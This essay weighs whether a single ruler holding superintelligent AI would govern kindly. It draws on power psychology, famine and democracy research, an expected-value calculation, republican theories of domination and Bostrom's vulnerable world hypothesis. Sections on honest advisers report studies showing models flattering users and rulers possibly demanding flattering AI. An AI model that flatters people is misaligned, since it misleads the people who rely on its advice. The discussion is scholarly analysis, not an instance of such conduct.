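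Smaller and tidier experiments have had problems too. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked participants to recall a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Thirty-three percent of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it read correctly only from their own point of view, against 12 percent of the others. The psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people neglect other perspectives, but the experiment had only 57 participants. A large replication project, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), repeated one of the experiments from the same paper with students at 20 sites and an online sample, and did not find the effect. The project replicated only three of the ten effects it tested.

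*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with real money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid, and some options raised the leader's own pay while shrinking the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders who had more followers or a wider choice of options took more money this way. The second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Leaders who had scored as honest behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Nobody could depose these leaders, so fear of losing power cannot explain their selfishness. However, they gained from harming their followers, which Herd's ruler supposedly would not.

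Other results support Herd. Close to his idea that insecurity makes powerful people nasty, *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) found in four studies that people with power became more aggressive if they felt incompetent, and that boosting their sense of self-worth removed the aggression. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) suggests that power mostly brings out the character people already have. It reports that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral was a small part of their identity, and less selfish if it was a large part.

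These findings can't support strong conclusions about secure rulers. The participants were mostly students and office workers, their power lasted minutes or at most a career, and their friends and employers could still disapprove of them. That disapproval may be much of what keeps people decent. If so, a person whom nobody can punish, sack or shun lacks a restraint that no experiment has removed, and feeling secure would not replace it.

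Rulers might not feel secure for a long time, because several people could end up with rival superintelligences. Cousin_it expects the winners of such a contest to be those who spend least on ordinary people, since anything spent on them can't be spent on the struggle. Herd agrees that competition makes rulers worse and that the transition could be rough, but he is optimistic about a single ruler, or a small group that cooperates, after the struggle has ended.

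### Advisers who tell the truth

Herd thinks much of the killing under dictators came from error. He mentions a regional party boss who promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple meat production, and did so by slaughtering so many animals that output collapsed in later years. Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows was a similar error, since sparrows eat insects as well as grain. Herd estimates that famines from bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as deliberate malice, depending on how one counts deaths that a ruler foresaw and accepted. A superintelligent adviser with no career to protect would have warned against such schemes.

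Mao might not have listened to honest reports even if he had received more of them. In July 1959, with famine spreading, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote to him criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who agreed with him, and the famine went on for two more years. Mao received few honest reports partly because he punished the people who made them.

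Cousin_it predicts that rulers, who have always liked yes-men, will choose AI that flatters them. He sees the American government's insistence on using Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions as an early sign. A ruler who spends their time with a flattering AI could gradually withdraw into a private world where other people seem less important and then less real.

Herd concedes that today's models are sycophantic, but he expects the problem to shrink as they improve, because a system that cannot tell truth from flattery would be bad at strategy. A ruler could still order his AI to flatter him, but he would know he had given the order, and Herd thinks people deceive themselves most successfully when they don't notice they are doing it. He also doubts that anyone bold enough to seize the world would avoid criticism. In a footnote, however, he allows that rulers tend to get rid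 of people who raise painful questions and may tell their AI to stop raising them.

The available evidence favours cousin_it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and preferred to use it again. These were ordinary people who had not asked for flattery and could have had a franker adviser without losing anything, yet they did not recognise the flattery as a defect.

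### When kindness costs almost nothing

A noble who freed his serfs would have impoverished himself, but a ruler with self-improving factories could make every human wealthier than a medieval king and hardly notice the expense. Herd argues that even a slight preference for other people's happiness would be enough to make a ruler share, and few people give exactly nothing to charity. If a ruler controlled output a thousand times as large as today's and gave the public 1 percent, the public would have ten times what the whole world produces now.

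This is Herd's strongest argument about material welfare, but a ruler who can easily provide for his subjects can satisfy his other wishes just as easily. If he can feed a billion people at no cost, he can also make them attend his parades at no cost. Cousin_it has argued elsewhere on the forum that the powerful have a small urge to be charitable and also an urge to lord it over others, and that a huge gap in power lets them act freely on both. In the debate he adds that a ruler who wants to be generous need not choose us as the recipients. He could keep the people he likes best, or have his machines design more pleasing ones.

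A ruler may also do harm because he means well. Cousin_it gives the examples of conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet attempt to create a new kind of man. A believer who is certain that heresy leads to eternal torment could impose his faith out of love. Herd expects basically good people to permit free speech and thought because controlling people's minds seems so plainly evil, but many sincere rulers have not seen it that way. Herd does list moral blindness among the risks, including the possibility that a decent ruler never recognises that some AI systems are conscious and can suffer.

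As a rough test of whether people help others when it takes little sacrifice, cousin_it points to homelessness in rich countries, which voters and billionaires could reduce for a small share of their income but mostly don't. He treats history as an upper limit on how good we can assume people to be. Herd would answer that even the rich still compete for status and worry about the future, so giving always requires some sacrifice from them. I think both are partly right, but helping others has been getting more affordable for a long time, and the rich have not simply given the poor whatever they could easily spare.

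### Reflection and comfort

Herd's case depends on how a ruler's aims would change after he takes power. He expects that most rulers would come to roughly the same aims if they had centuries to think, an honest adviser and other people to talk to. They would leave people free and promote everyone's wellbeing, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. A ruler might insist on a public holiday in his honour for the first thousand years, but Herd finds it hard to believe that a grudge or a silly preference would last for ever. He also thinks most people would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy.

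One commenter replied that comfort makes people complacent. People usually examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and only after entertainment and shopping have failed to distract them. A superintelligence could supply distractions that never fail. The commenter asked readers to imagine giving all this power to a three-year-old whose mind would mature only at the child's request. We would not expect the child to become a wise adult, and an adult whose every wish is granted might be in a similar position.

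The same commenter read Herd as assuming that there is some small chance each day that the ruler asks his AI to make him wiser. If that chance stays constant, he is almost certain to ask eventually. But he might first make a request that keeps him from ever asking for wisdom, such as to be perfectly content with his present opinions. If the daily chance is one in a thousand for the wise request and three in a thousand for the other, the wise request comes first only about one time in four, even if he lives forever. The odds depend on the ratio between the two chances, which nobody knows.

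The adviser would affect that ratio. An AI that keeps pointing out contradictions in what the ruler says will push him towards different beliefs than one that recommends Confucianism or a new religion of its own design. Even without this influence, a ruler's values need not move in one direction. In the comment thread *alignment to evil*, one participant pointed out that the circle of beings a dictator cares about could shrink or oscillate instead of growing, for instance if years of playing with people like dolls made him callous. The other participant admitted they had no confidence in any particular answer.

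Herd responded to the complacency objection by dropping the need for moral growth. Herd argued that an average person's present values, applied with great power and intelligence, would already produce good things, because the ruler only has to tell his AI to make people's lives better. That is consistent, but the argument again depends entirely on the ruler having goodwill and on generosity requiring little of him. It also gives up moral growth, which was supposed to correct a ruler who started out with the wrong values.

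### Famine and the vote

Famine provides much better historical evidence than most things do about how rulers treat people who can't remove them. Cousin_it notes that regular famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule and stopped with independence, an argument he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, who made it famous. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The last big Indian famine, in Bengal in 1943, killed about three million people four years before independence. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961, while the government left its policies uncorrected for three years. Sen explains the difference by incentives, since famines are easy to prevent with public jobs and food relief, and a government that faces elections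 and newspapers will suffer if it fails to act.

Critics have disputed both the history and the explanation in Sen's argument. India gained independence and democracy alongside other changes, and British India had already gone from about 1908 to 1943 without a major famine, helped by railways and official relief codes. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that Sen relies partly on assumptions about human motivation, and tests his argument against the 1966 and 1967 drought in the state of Bihar.

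Official records for Bihar show 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, according to *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007). In a population of about 50 million, that is roughly 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second. The records are poor, and some demographers think a large toll can be neither established nor ruled out from them, though infant deaths rose most in the districts that the drought hit hardest. The politicians hardly behaved as Sen's theory would suggest. The central government at first denied how serious the crisis was. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, and only after it lost did the new government declare one. About 2.5 million tons of grain eventually arrived, half of what the state had asked for and most of it from the United States.

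Malawi is a later exception. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, found that people starved there despite competing parties, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames the country's worsening relations with the foreign donors it then depended on.

In place of Sen's rule, Plümper and Neumayer propose that every government weighs how famine relief would affect its political support. Doing nothing loses the support of the hungry, while relief loses some support among everyone else, who must pay for it through taxes or higher food prices. A democracy may therefore neglect a famine that affects a small minority, and an autocracy can often feed its own elite and ignore the rest. Their analysis of 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000 supports the prediction that famine deaths are possible in democracies but likely to be lower than in autocracies. The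 exceptions to Sen's rule are consistent with this weaker claim. Even if every extra death in the Bihar records was due to the famine, the toll was less than a tenth of Bengal's.

### Incomes and infant deaths

Famines are rare, so broader measures matter too. In 1999 Sen thought it very plausible that democracy had no clear effect on economic growth in either direction. But in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20 percent in the long run. Countries often become democratic during a slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. They instead compared countries whose incomes had been moving in similar ways. Democracies seemed to invest more and do more for schooling and health.

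The evidence on whether democracy reduces infant mortality is mixed. Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, argued that earlier studies had overstated democracy's benefits because they lacked data from autocracies that were doing well. Once he corrected for this and for lasting differences between countries, democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths. Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys from 28 countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. Infant deaths fell by 12 per thousand births, apparently because health services improved. Comparing siblings rules out many differences between families, but other changes in a country at the same time could have contributed to the fall.

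On the whole, people do somewhat better under rulers they can remove, and much better when something goes badly wrong. This doesn't show that they would do badly under a ruler who needed no one, because every government in these studies depended on somebody, whether voters, officers or a ruling party. In Plümper and Neumayer's calculation, a ruler who needs no support loses nothing by either feeding people or letting them starve. The theory therefore doesn't predict which the ruler would do, and Herd is right that the outcome would depend on the ruler's preferences. The economic findings apply even less to such a ruler, since they partly reflect how well governments school and employ people, and people's work might no longer matter.

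The famine record is still some evidence about those preferences. If famines are as easy to prevent as Sen says, then kindness already took little effort, and rulers who faced no election often failed to provide it. North Korea is the hardest case for Herd. In the late 1990s other countries gave it free food. Plümper and Neumayer describe how the government obstructed the agencies that wanted to monitor distribution, and how much of the food went to officials and soldiers while whole regions got none. Herd could reply that a frightened regime wanted its army fed and foreigners kept out, and that a secure one would have let them in. He may be right, but no ruler has ever been secure enough to test this.

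### Working with the odds

Suppose we accept Herd's estimate of a 1 to 10 percent chance that the ruler turns out to be horrible. Let p be the chance of that outcome, G the gain over the present in the good case, and L the loss compared with the present in the bad case. The expected change is (1 − p)G − pL, so the gamble is worse than the present when L/G is greater than (1 − p)/p.

If the horrible outcome has a 1 percent chance, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad as the good one is good to make the gamble a bad one, but at 10 percent, more than 9 times is enough. At 10 percent, the gamble breaks even for someone who would barely accept living one day of the horrible life in return for nine days of the good one. Many people would refuse that trade if the horrible day involved torture, and some would refuse it even for ninety-nine good days.

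If 1 percent and 10 percent seem equally likely to be right, the figure to use is their average, 5.5 percent, which gives a break-even ratio of about 17. Averaging the two break-even ratios, 99 and 9, would wrongly give 54, because the expected loss depends on the average chance. The larger estimate therefore has the most influence on the result, and a few percentage points of extra pessimism about the ruler matter more than they might seem to.

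The formula compares the gamble only with the present. Suppose that another future were certain to be available, in which power is spread out and the gain is half that of the good case. The gamble would then be worth taking only if its expected change were more than 0.5G, rather than more than zero. Setting (1 − p)G − pL equal to 0.5G gives a lower break-even ratio, (0.5 − p)/p.

| Chance of a horrible ruler | Break-even L/G against the present | Break-even L/G against a sure half of the gain |
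|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 | 49 |
| 5.5 percent | 17 | 8 |
| 10 percent | 9 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 3 | 1 |

No such future is certain, and Herd thinks the realistic alternatives are more dangerous than a single ruler. Someone who agrees with him should compare the gamble of a single ruler with the gamble of those alternatives, not with the present.

The calculation also leaves out outcomes between wonderful and horrible. If there were a 10 percent chance of horror and a 30 percent chance of a dull world no better than today's, the good case would have a 60 percent chance, and the break-even ratio would drop from 9 to 6. Herd thinks that mediocre futures would rarely last because rulers would get bored with them, but this depends on his claim about reflection, which has the least evidence.

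G and L also differ from person to person. A Dane has less to gain than an Eritrean and more to lose, so the same odds could be a good bet for the Eritrean and a terrible one for the Dane, and an average across humanity would hide this. The horrible outcome might also last longer than the good one or involve far more people, particularly if the ruler could lock it in and create new minds to rule over.

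The value of p is a guess about the people now most likely to gain control, and Herd says he is very uncertain about it. It assumes that the AI does what the ruler wants, so the risk that it doesn't must be added separately. The calculation also counts only how well people's lives go. If living at another person's mercy is bad in itself, even the good case involves some loss, and G is overstated.

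## Freedom under a well-meaning ruler

Suppose Herd's hopes come true. The ruler is kind, an honest AI advises him, and everyone is rich, safe and left alone. The ruler could take all of this away at any time, from everyone or from one person who annoyed him, but he never does. It is not obvious that his subjects have lost anything.

Republican philosophers think people under a well-meaning ruler have lost their freedom. (The name refers to the Roman republic, not the American party.) In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) traces the idea to the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave. A slave with an easy-going master could do more than other slaves, but he was still unfree because he depended on his master's will.

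### The kind master

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) adopts Pettit's 1996 definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A master who lets her slave choose his work, his friends and his wife, and has never overruled him, still dominates him, because she could overrule him whenever she liked and nobody would punish her.

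For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference doesn't dominate you if you control it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. If the friend withholds the key tonight, the drinker still controls the interference because he set its terms. If the friend had taken the key uninvited, that would be domination, even if done out of concern for the drinker's liver.

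A definition this wide also covers a mugger in an empty street. Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that the definition is too broad to capture domination as a social reality. Pettit accepts that the mugger dominates you, but he objects most to power over the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as whom to associate with, where to live and what to say. He also doesn't demand perfect protection, only enough that people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of their power to interfere.

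An employee whose boss could sack her for criticising the government fails this test even if the boss has never sacked anyone. She can at least look for another job. The subjects of a ruler who controls everything have nowhere else to go, and all their basic liberties depend on his continued goodwill.

### The slave and the citizen

The older and simpler view is that you are free to the extent that nobody interferes with you. The two views can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose a slave makes a hundred choices a month and his master overrules one of them. A citizen also makes a hundred, and the law blocks twenty of them. She can't build on her land without a permit, drive home after four glasses of wine, or keep all of her wages.

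If we count only interference, the slave, with 99 choices, is freer than the citizen, with 80. Republicans consider the citizen freer because the master could have overruled any of the slave's hundred choices, while nobody stopped the citizen at will. This ranking holds only if she and her fellow citizens can challenge the law in court, vote out the people who made it, and hold officials to the same rules. If an official could refuse her a permit because he disliked her, he would dominate her too.

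Many people find this half of the theory harder to accept than the half about slaves. Simpson mentions Pettit's statement that imprisonment need not take away a person's freedom. Critics see this as a sign that the theory describes something other than freedom.

Defenders of non-interference reply that the simple count overstates the slave's freedom, because he may have avoided many choices he knew his master would block. If there were thirty of these, 31 of his hundred choices were closed to him and 69 were open. The citizen's twenty already includes everything the law forbids, whether she tries it or not, so she still has 80 open.

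Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, adds that we should count combinations of actions as well as single ones. The slave may be free to quarrel with his master on Monday and free to visit his sister on Tuesday, but he isn't free to do both if the quarrel would prevent the visit. The citizen can criticise the planning office on Monday and still drive to her sister's on Tuesday. Jonah Goldwater, who also defends the view of freedom as non-interference, argues that regulation interferes with people but protects them from greater interference. If thieves, employers and neighbours would have stopped the citizen more often without the law than the law itself does, she has gained by it.

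None of this helps if the master really would overrule only one choice in a hundred, whatever the slave tried. But the master may die or sell him. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the slave passes permanently to someone who overrules half of his choices. After ten years, there is a 40 percent chance that this has happened, and the expected number of overruled choices is about 21 a month, slightly more than the citizen's twenty. On this view, being a well-treated slave is bad mostly because he risks being treated badly later.

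The calculation changes if the ruler has advanced AI. If AI kept him in power indefinitely and kept him kind, there would be no risk of a bad successor. The loss of freedom would then be close to zero for someone who measures freedom by the probability of interference, but as great as ever for a republican, because nobody could take away the ruler's power.

### Whether probability captures the loss

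Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer are the main defenders of the view that probable interference accounts for everything republicans care about. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, distinguishes two ways this could be true. Domination might be a pattern of probable interference, or it might be something distinct that usually accompanies it. If it is distinct, we should be able to learn which one matters from a case where one occurs without the other.

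Kramer imagines a man who is strong enough to exploit everyone around him, but who is a diffident recluse and firmly has no wish to. His neighbours don't adjust their behaviour to please him, and there is almost no chance that he will interfere with them. Republicans must say that the recluse has severely curtailed his neighbours' freedom, and Kramer thinks this distorts the situation.

Pettit answers that a person's power over you is a fact about the actual world and gives you grounds for complaint however unlikely he is to use it. That is plausible for the slave's owner but less so for the recluse. A kind ruler falls somewhere between them. He has no wish to harm anyone, but he governs, and people would constantly adjust their behaviour to him. They would want his favour for their projects, and even those who wanted nothing from him would be careful what they said around people who did.

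Republicans also have to explain why people aren't all unfree simply because others could interfere with them, as a stranger could by stabbing them. Their usual answer is that the stranger can't do this with impunity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised 2026) questions whether "with impunity" has a precise meaning. It is unclear whether prosecuting 70 percent of stabbings would be enough to rule out impunity, and even a rate of 100 percent may be little comfort to a victim.

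More recently, Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed ignoring a person's possible bad intentions if public knowledge that he lacks them would make no practical difference. In a society where husbands may control their wives, employers may offer a woman a job once they learn that her husband is kind. In a society that expects husbands not to interfere, the same news changes nothing, so she counts as free. News that an all-powerful ruler is kind would change almost everybody's plans, so by this standard he dominates them. Critics object that the test still depends on probability, because people disregard a threat when they think it unlikely enough. They also describe a husband who could lock his wife in the house, but she is dying and depressed and has no wish to leave. The news that he won't lock the door changes nobody's behaviour, yet she still seems to be in his power.

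### Masters who could combine

Simpson thinks the republican ideal is impossible to achieve. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could control a slave together, though none could alone. In the first version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two, since the eager master needs only one of them to join him. In the second version, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because he still has reason to stay in the masters' favor and only their own attitudes restrain them.

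He makes the same point with the example of a Dalit man, from the group that India's caste system treated as untouchable, who draws water from a village well. The man carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. If the other villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice, he has nothing to fear. But republicans say that another person's goodwill is not enough for freedom, so they should say the man is dominated. By the same reasoning, so is everybody who lives near other people.

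Pettit could deny that unorganised people have collective power, but Simpson thinks Pettit's theory depends on their having it, because only citizens acting together can stop a state from dominating each of them. If people who haven't yet organised can have the power to resist a government, they can also have the power to attack a neighbour, and so they dominate that neighbour. If they can't have that power, the government is unchecked and dominates each of them.

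In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit replied that a collection of people dominates you only when they know enough about one another's intentions to act together. Pettit gives the example of a café full of racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him if he told you to leave. He now adds a distinction between groups that can make new plans and groups that can only follow existing ones. A local council can decide how to deal with any new danger, while the lifeguards it hires have a few set responses. He argues that citizens are more like the lifeguards, because the constitution gives them plans for voting, protesting and suing the government, but none for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

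The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the appeal to shared awareness somewhat ad hoc, and notes that large enough or well-placed groups would still qualify. Simpson wrote in Ahmedabad, a city marked by anti-Muslim riots, and he thinks readers in rich and stable countries forget how easily a mob can form. I think he shows that no institution can make people entirely independent of one another's decency. He concludes that freedom needs civic virtue, meaning citizens and leaders who don't interfere wrongfully even when they could get away with it.

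Even if everyone must rely on somebody's virtue, relying on a kind ruler's is riskier than relying on many people's, because only one person has to turn against you. If each person independently has a one in two chance of joining an attack on you, an attack that needs ten people will go ahead about one time in a thousand, while an attack that needs only one will go ahead half the time. The real difference is smaller because people in a mob influence each other. But someone usually has to persuade them, and a ruler with an obedient AI workforce would not need to persuade anyone.

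### Inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans are right to use slavery as an example but misdescribe what is wrong with it. According to Pettit, who argues against him, Kolodny holds that the wrong done to a slave is subordination, or ranking as another person's inferior. Someone can rank below you because he is in your power, because he has less power than you over third parties, or because people show him less respect for no good reason. Such inequality is less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Kolodny treats caste and bondage as the extreme cases because they are none of these.

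Subordination also depends on how people act and feel. The stronger party must use or welcome his power, or the weaker must submit to it. Pettit applies this to Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had only goodwill towards Nora and regretted the power the law gave him, she would no longer be subordinate to him, but he would still dominate her because the law would let him change his mind. Pettit therefore thinks Kolodny's ideal makes a much weaker case for changing the law.

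A kind ruler would find it hard to escape Kolodny's complaint, because ruling means using power. Kolodny lists conditions that would stop ordinary officials' power from making them anyone's superior. They must use it only for impersonal reasons, obey the same rules as everyone else, answer to the citizens, and govern people who have equal opportunity to influence their decisions. A ruler could meet the first two conditions through self-discipline, but he could not be accountable if nobody could remove him. However, Kolodny leaves open whether every condition is necessary, and specifically whether equal influence is.

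Kolodny also says that only individual people can be someone's superior, so a company or a state can't subordinate you, although the people who run it can. If AI systems ever governed without any person directing them, no person would rank above any other. Oddly, on this view, there might then be no subordination even if the systems controlled every detail of people's lives. Republicans could more easily explain what was wrong, provided the systems had something like a will and knew what they could do.

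### Whether unused power harms anyone

A welfarist judges an outcome only by how well people's lives go. Imagine two islands where people live identical lives, with the same friendships, work, pleasures and deaths. On one island, a man in a locked room has a switch that would cut off the water, but he never touches it and nobody else knows it exists. A welfarist would say that he has made nobody's life worse.

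Pettit believes that people who learn afterwards that they were in someone's power will recognise that they were in a bad position all along. The welfarist can agree that they will be upset but attribute this to the discovery, which nobody on the island makes. This reply is uncomfortable for republicans because, as *Preserving Republican Freedom* notes, the usual reasons for valuing non-domination concern people's wellbeing. Republicans could answer that wellbeing includes more than what happens to people or how they feel, or they could follow the German philosopher Rainer Forst, who argues for non-domination on grounds of moral duty.

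The hidden switch is a difficult case for republicans, and I doubt they can make the loss on that island seem large. But political power is rarely secret. People who know about it flatter, keep quiet and teach their children to be careful. Welfarists can count all of this as harm, along with the risk that the ruler will change or make a mistake nobody can correct. Most of these harms would shrink under a ruler who was publicly known to be kind and certain to remain so. Anyone who would still object to his rule cares about something besides welfare, as many people do, including those who would refuse to become contented slaves.

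### Who holds the power over an algorithm

Hamilton applies Pettit's definition to social media and digital advertising. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid interference by an advertising system he can't control. This is a minor inconvenience and doesn't threaten the basic liberties that concern Pettit most. A company's power over what people read and believe matters more. In one experiment, Facebook made some users' news feeds more positive or more negative, and their own posts moved in the same direction.

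Hamilton writes that algorithms themselves dominate people. Pettit's account makes that doubtful, because he thinks an agent must know about its power in order to dominate, and an advertising algorithm has no such knowledge. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that governing by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no will. Simpson similarly allows that machines might one day protect people without depending on anyone's goodwill. But this works only if nobody can redirect the machines, since everyone they protect would depend on the goodwill of any person who could.

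Several parties can hold such power over the same system. Sparks and Jayaram consider a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The bank, as the deployer, can refuse applicants at will if they have no way to challenge the result. If the bank bought the model, the developer may be able to change how the model treats people without the bank noticing. A developer can also block a deployer's access, as OpenAI did when Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot candidate for mayor. Voters had no say in that decision, though many people will approve of it.

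States can use a company's power as well as limit it. Elon Musk complied when Turkish leaders asked X to censor some posts before an important election. Hamilton recounts that Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook had to decide whether to block the military's posts, and the Rohingya had no authority over that decision. In the United States, much of the concern about TikTok was that the Chinese government could use the app's Chinese owner to influence what Americans saw.

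Hamilton gives companies some credit for offering buttons that hide unwanted posts or ask apps not to track the user. These buttons help, but companies can remove them, so by Pettit's standard users still depend on the companies' goodwill. Deleting your account doesn't solve the problem either, because avoiding Google's data collection might mean giving up the internet and perhaps your job, and you would still live under politicians whom other users had elected.

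An effective check for the loan applicant would be a right to learn why the bank refused and to appeal to someone who can reverse the decision against the bank's wishes. Sparks and Jayaram would accept another automated system as the judge of such an appeal. That could work if the bank and its supplier had no control over the second system, but the same developer might have built both. A ruler who controlled all the strongest AI could offer his subjects a polite and fair-minded appeal system for every decision, but it would not check his power if he could change its verdicts.

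Checks on power must also work across borders. Hamilton thinks national governments are too slow and too local to restrain multinational companies, and proposes stronger bodies like the European Union. A body strong enough to restrain all these companies would also need checks on its own power.

### Contestable law or another master

Republicans give the state a central role. Pettit expects domination to be common without law, because stronger people could do what they liked to weaker ones. To keep the state from becoming a master itself, he would deny it the power to trap people inside its borders, to single anyone out, or to choose its laws regardless of what citizens want. He relies on constitutional limits, independent courts, elections and public protest to do this. If the system works and the government decides to build a prison beside your house, you should have good reason to see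 this as bad luck, because a fair procedure would have produced the same decision even if no official had disliked you.

Anarchists reply that even if the decision is bad luck for the owner, her house is still demolished. Bakunin wrote that people beaten with a stick are not much happier if it is called the people's stick. The owner has one vote among millions, and her chance of an appeal depends on judges whom the state appoints and pays. Pettit says that having to live under some state is a historical necessity, not a sign of any particular state's power. To an anarchist, that sounds like telling a slave who may choose his owner that no owner is responsible for his slavery.

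Kramer unintentionally gives anarchists another argument. He points out that even under the rule of law, officials all acting together could remove any of a citizen's options, if necessary by killing her. He concludes that freedom can't require independence from other people's wills, since nobody under any government would then be free. An anarchist can instead keep that requirement and accept that nobody under a government is free.

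Pettit's answer to Simpson also weakens his defence of the state. He says that citizens are no danger to individuals because they can act together only on plans the constitution provides. But a government that controls the police and the courts can cancel an election or ignore a ruling, and citizens then need a plan the constitution did not provide. Pettit allows that they might improvise one, as Americans did when they adopted a new constitution in 1787, but he describes this as a power people might acquire rather than one they already have. He also criticises La Boétie for assuming that subjects whose obedience keeps a tyrant in power could bring him down by refusing to obey, since they may have no way to coordinate. If so, the people's last defence against their own state is less secure than a republican needs it to be.

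Anarchists have a similar problem, because abolishing the police would still leave strong neighbours, rich employers and angry crowds. Simpson's villagers could attack the man at the well whether or not a state existed. Anarchists would have to protect him through some arrangement that didn't become a state, or rely on the villagers' good character, which republicans refuse to do.

Republicans and anarchists would both reject a kind ruler whom nobody could remove. They would disagree about a case where nine people controlled the strongest AI, but citizens could change the laws that bound the nine, courts could overrule them, and voters could dismiss them. A republican could accept this arrangement if the courts and voters had real power over the nine. Many anarchists would object that the nine and the courts were still giving orders to people who had never agreed to obey them.

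## The argument that control by a few is safer than wide access

Someone can agree that people are unfree under a ruler they cannot remove and still prefer that to being killed by a neighbour. Thomas Hobbes made this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), as the English civil wars were ending. He thought that people without a common power over them would live in constant fear, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with help from others. Each would have reason to attack first, either for gain or because the others might attack. Hobbes concluded that people should promise one another to obey a single sovereign, either one person or an assembly, whom they could not rightfully remove. Hobbes accepted that the sovereign might treat them badly, but he considered this hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war.

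### The urn of inventions

Technology could make Hobbes's weakest person far more dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and we can't put a drawn ball back.

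It was lucky that the materials for a nuclear bomb are very hard to produce, and only nine states have one. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found a way for anyone to make a bomb from everyday materials. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed right. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have banned the materials, executed people for owning them and paid informants. That is Bostrom's optimistic version, and in his pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

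Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

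The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, and Bostrom defines it by three features. States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states believe that their vital security is at stake. And people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many of them act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. ("Anarchic" refers here to gaps in control, such as the failure of even well-run states to prevent every murder, and not to anarchism.)

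### Types of vulnerability

Cheap bombs would create what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, will almost certainly bring about devastation. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability. If five people needed a year to build one small bomb, terrorists would become more dangerous, but most cities would survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one such team would be enough to devastate civilization.

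In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to cause destruction. During the Cold War both superpowers hid missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to find, each might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to.

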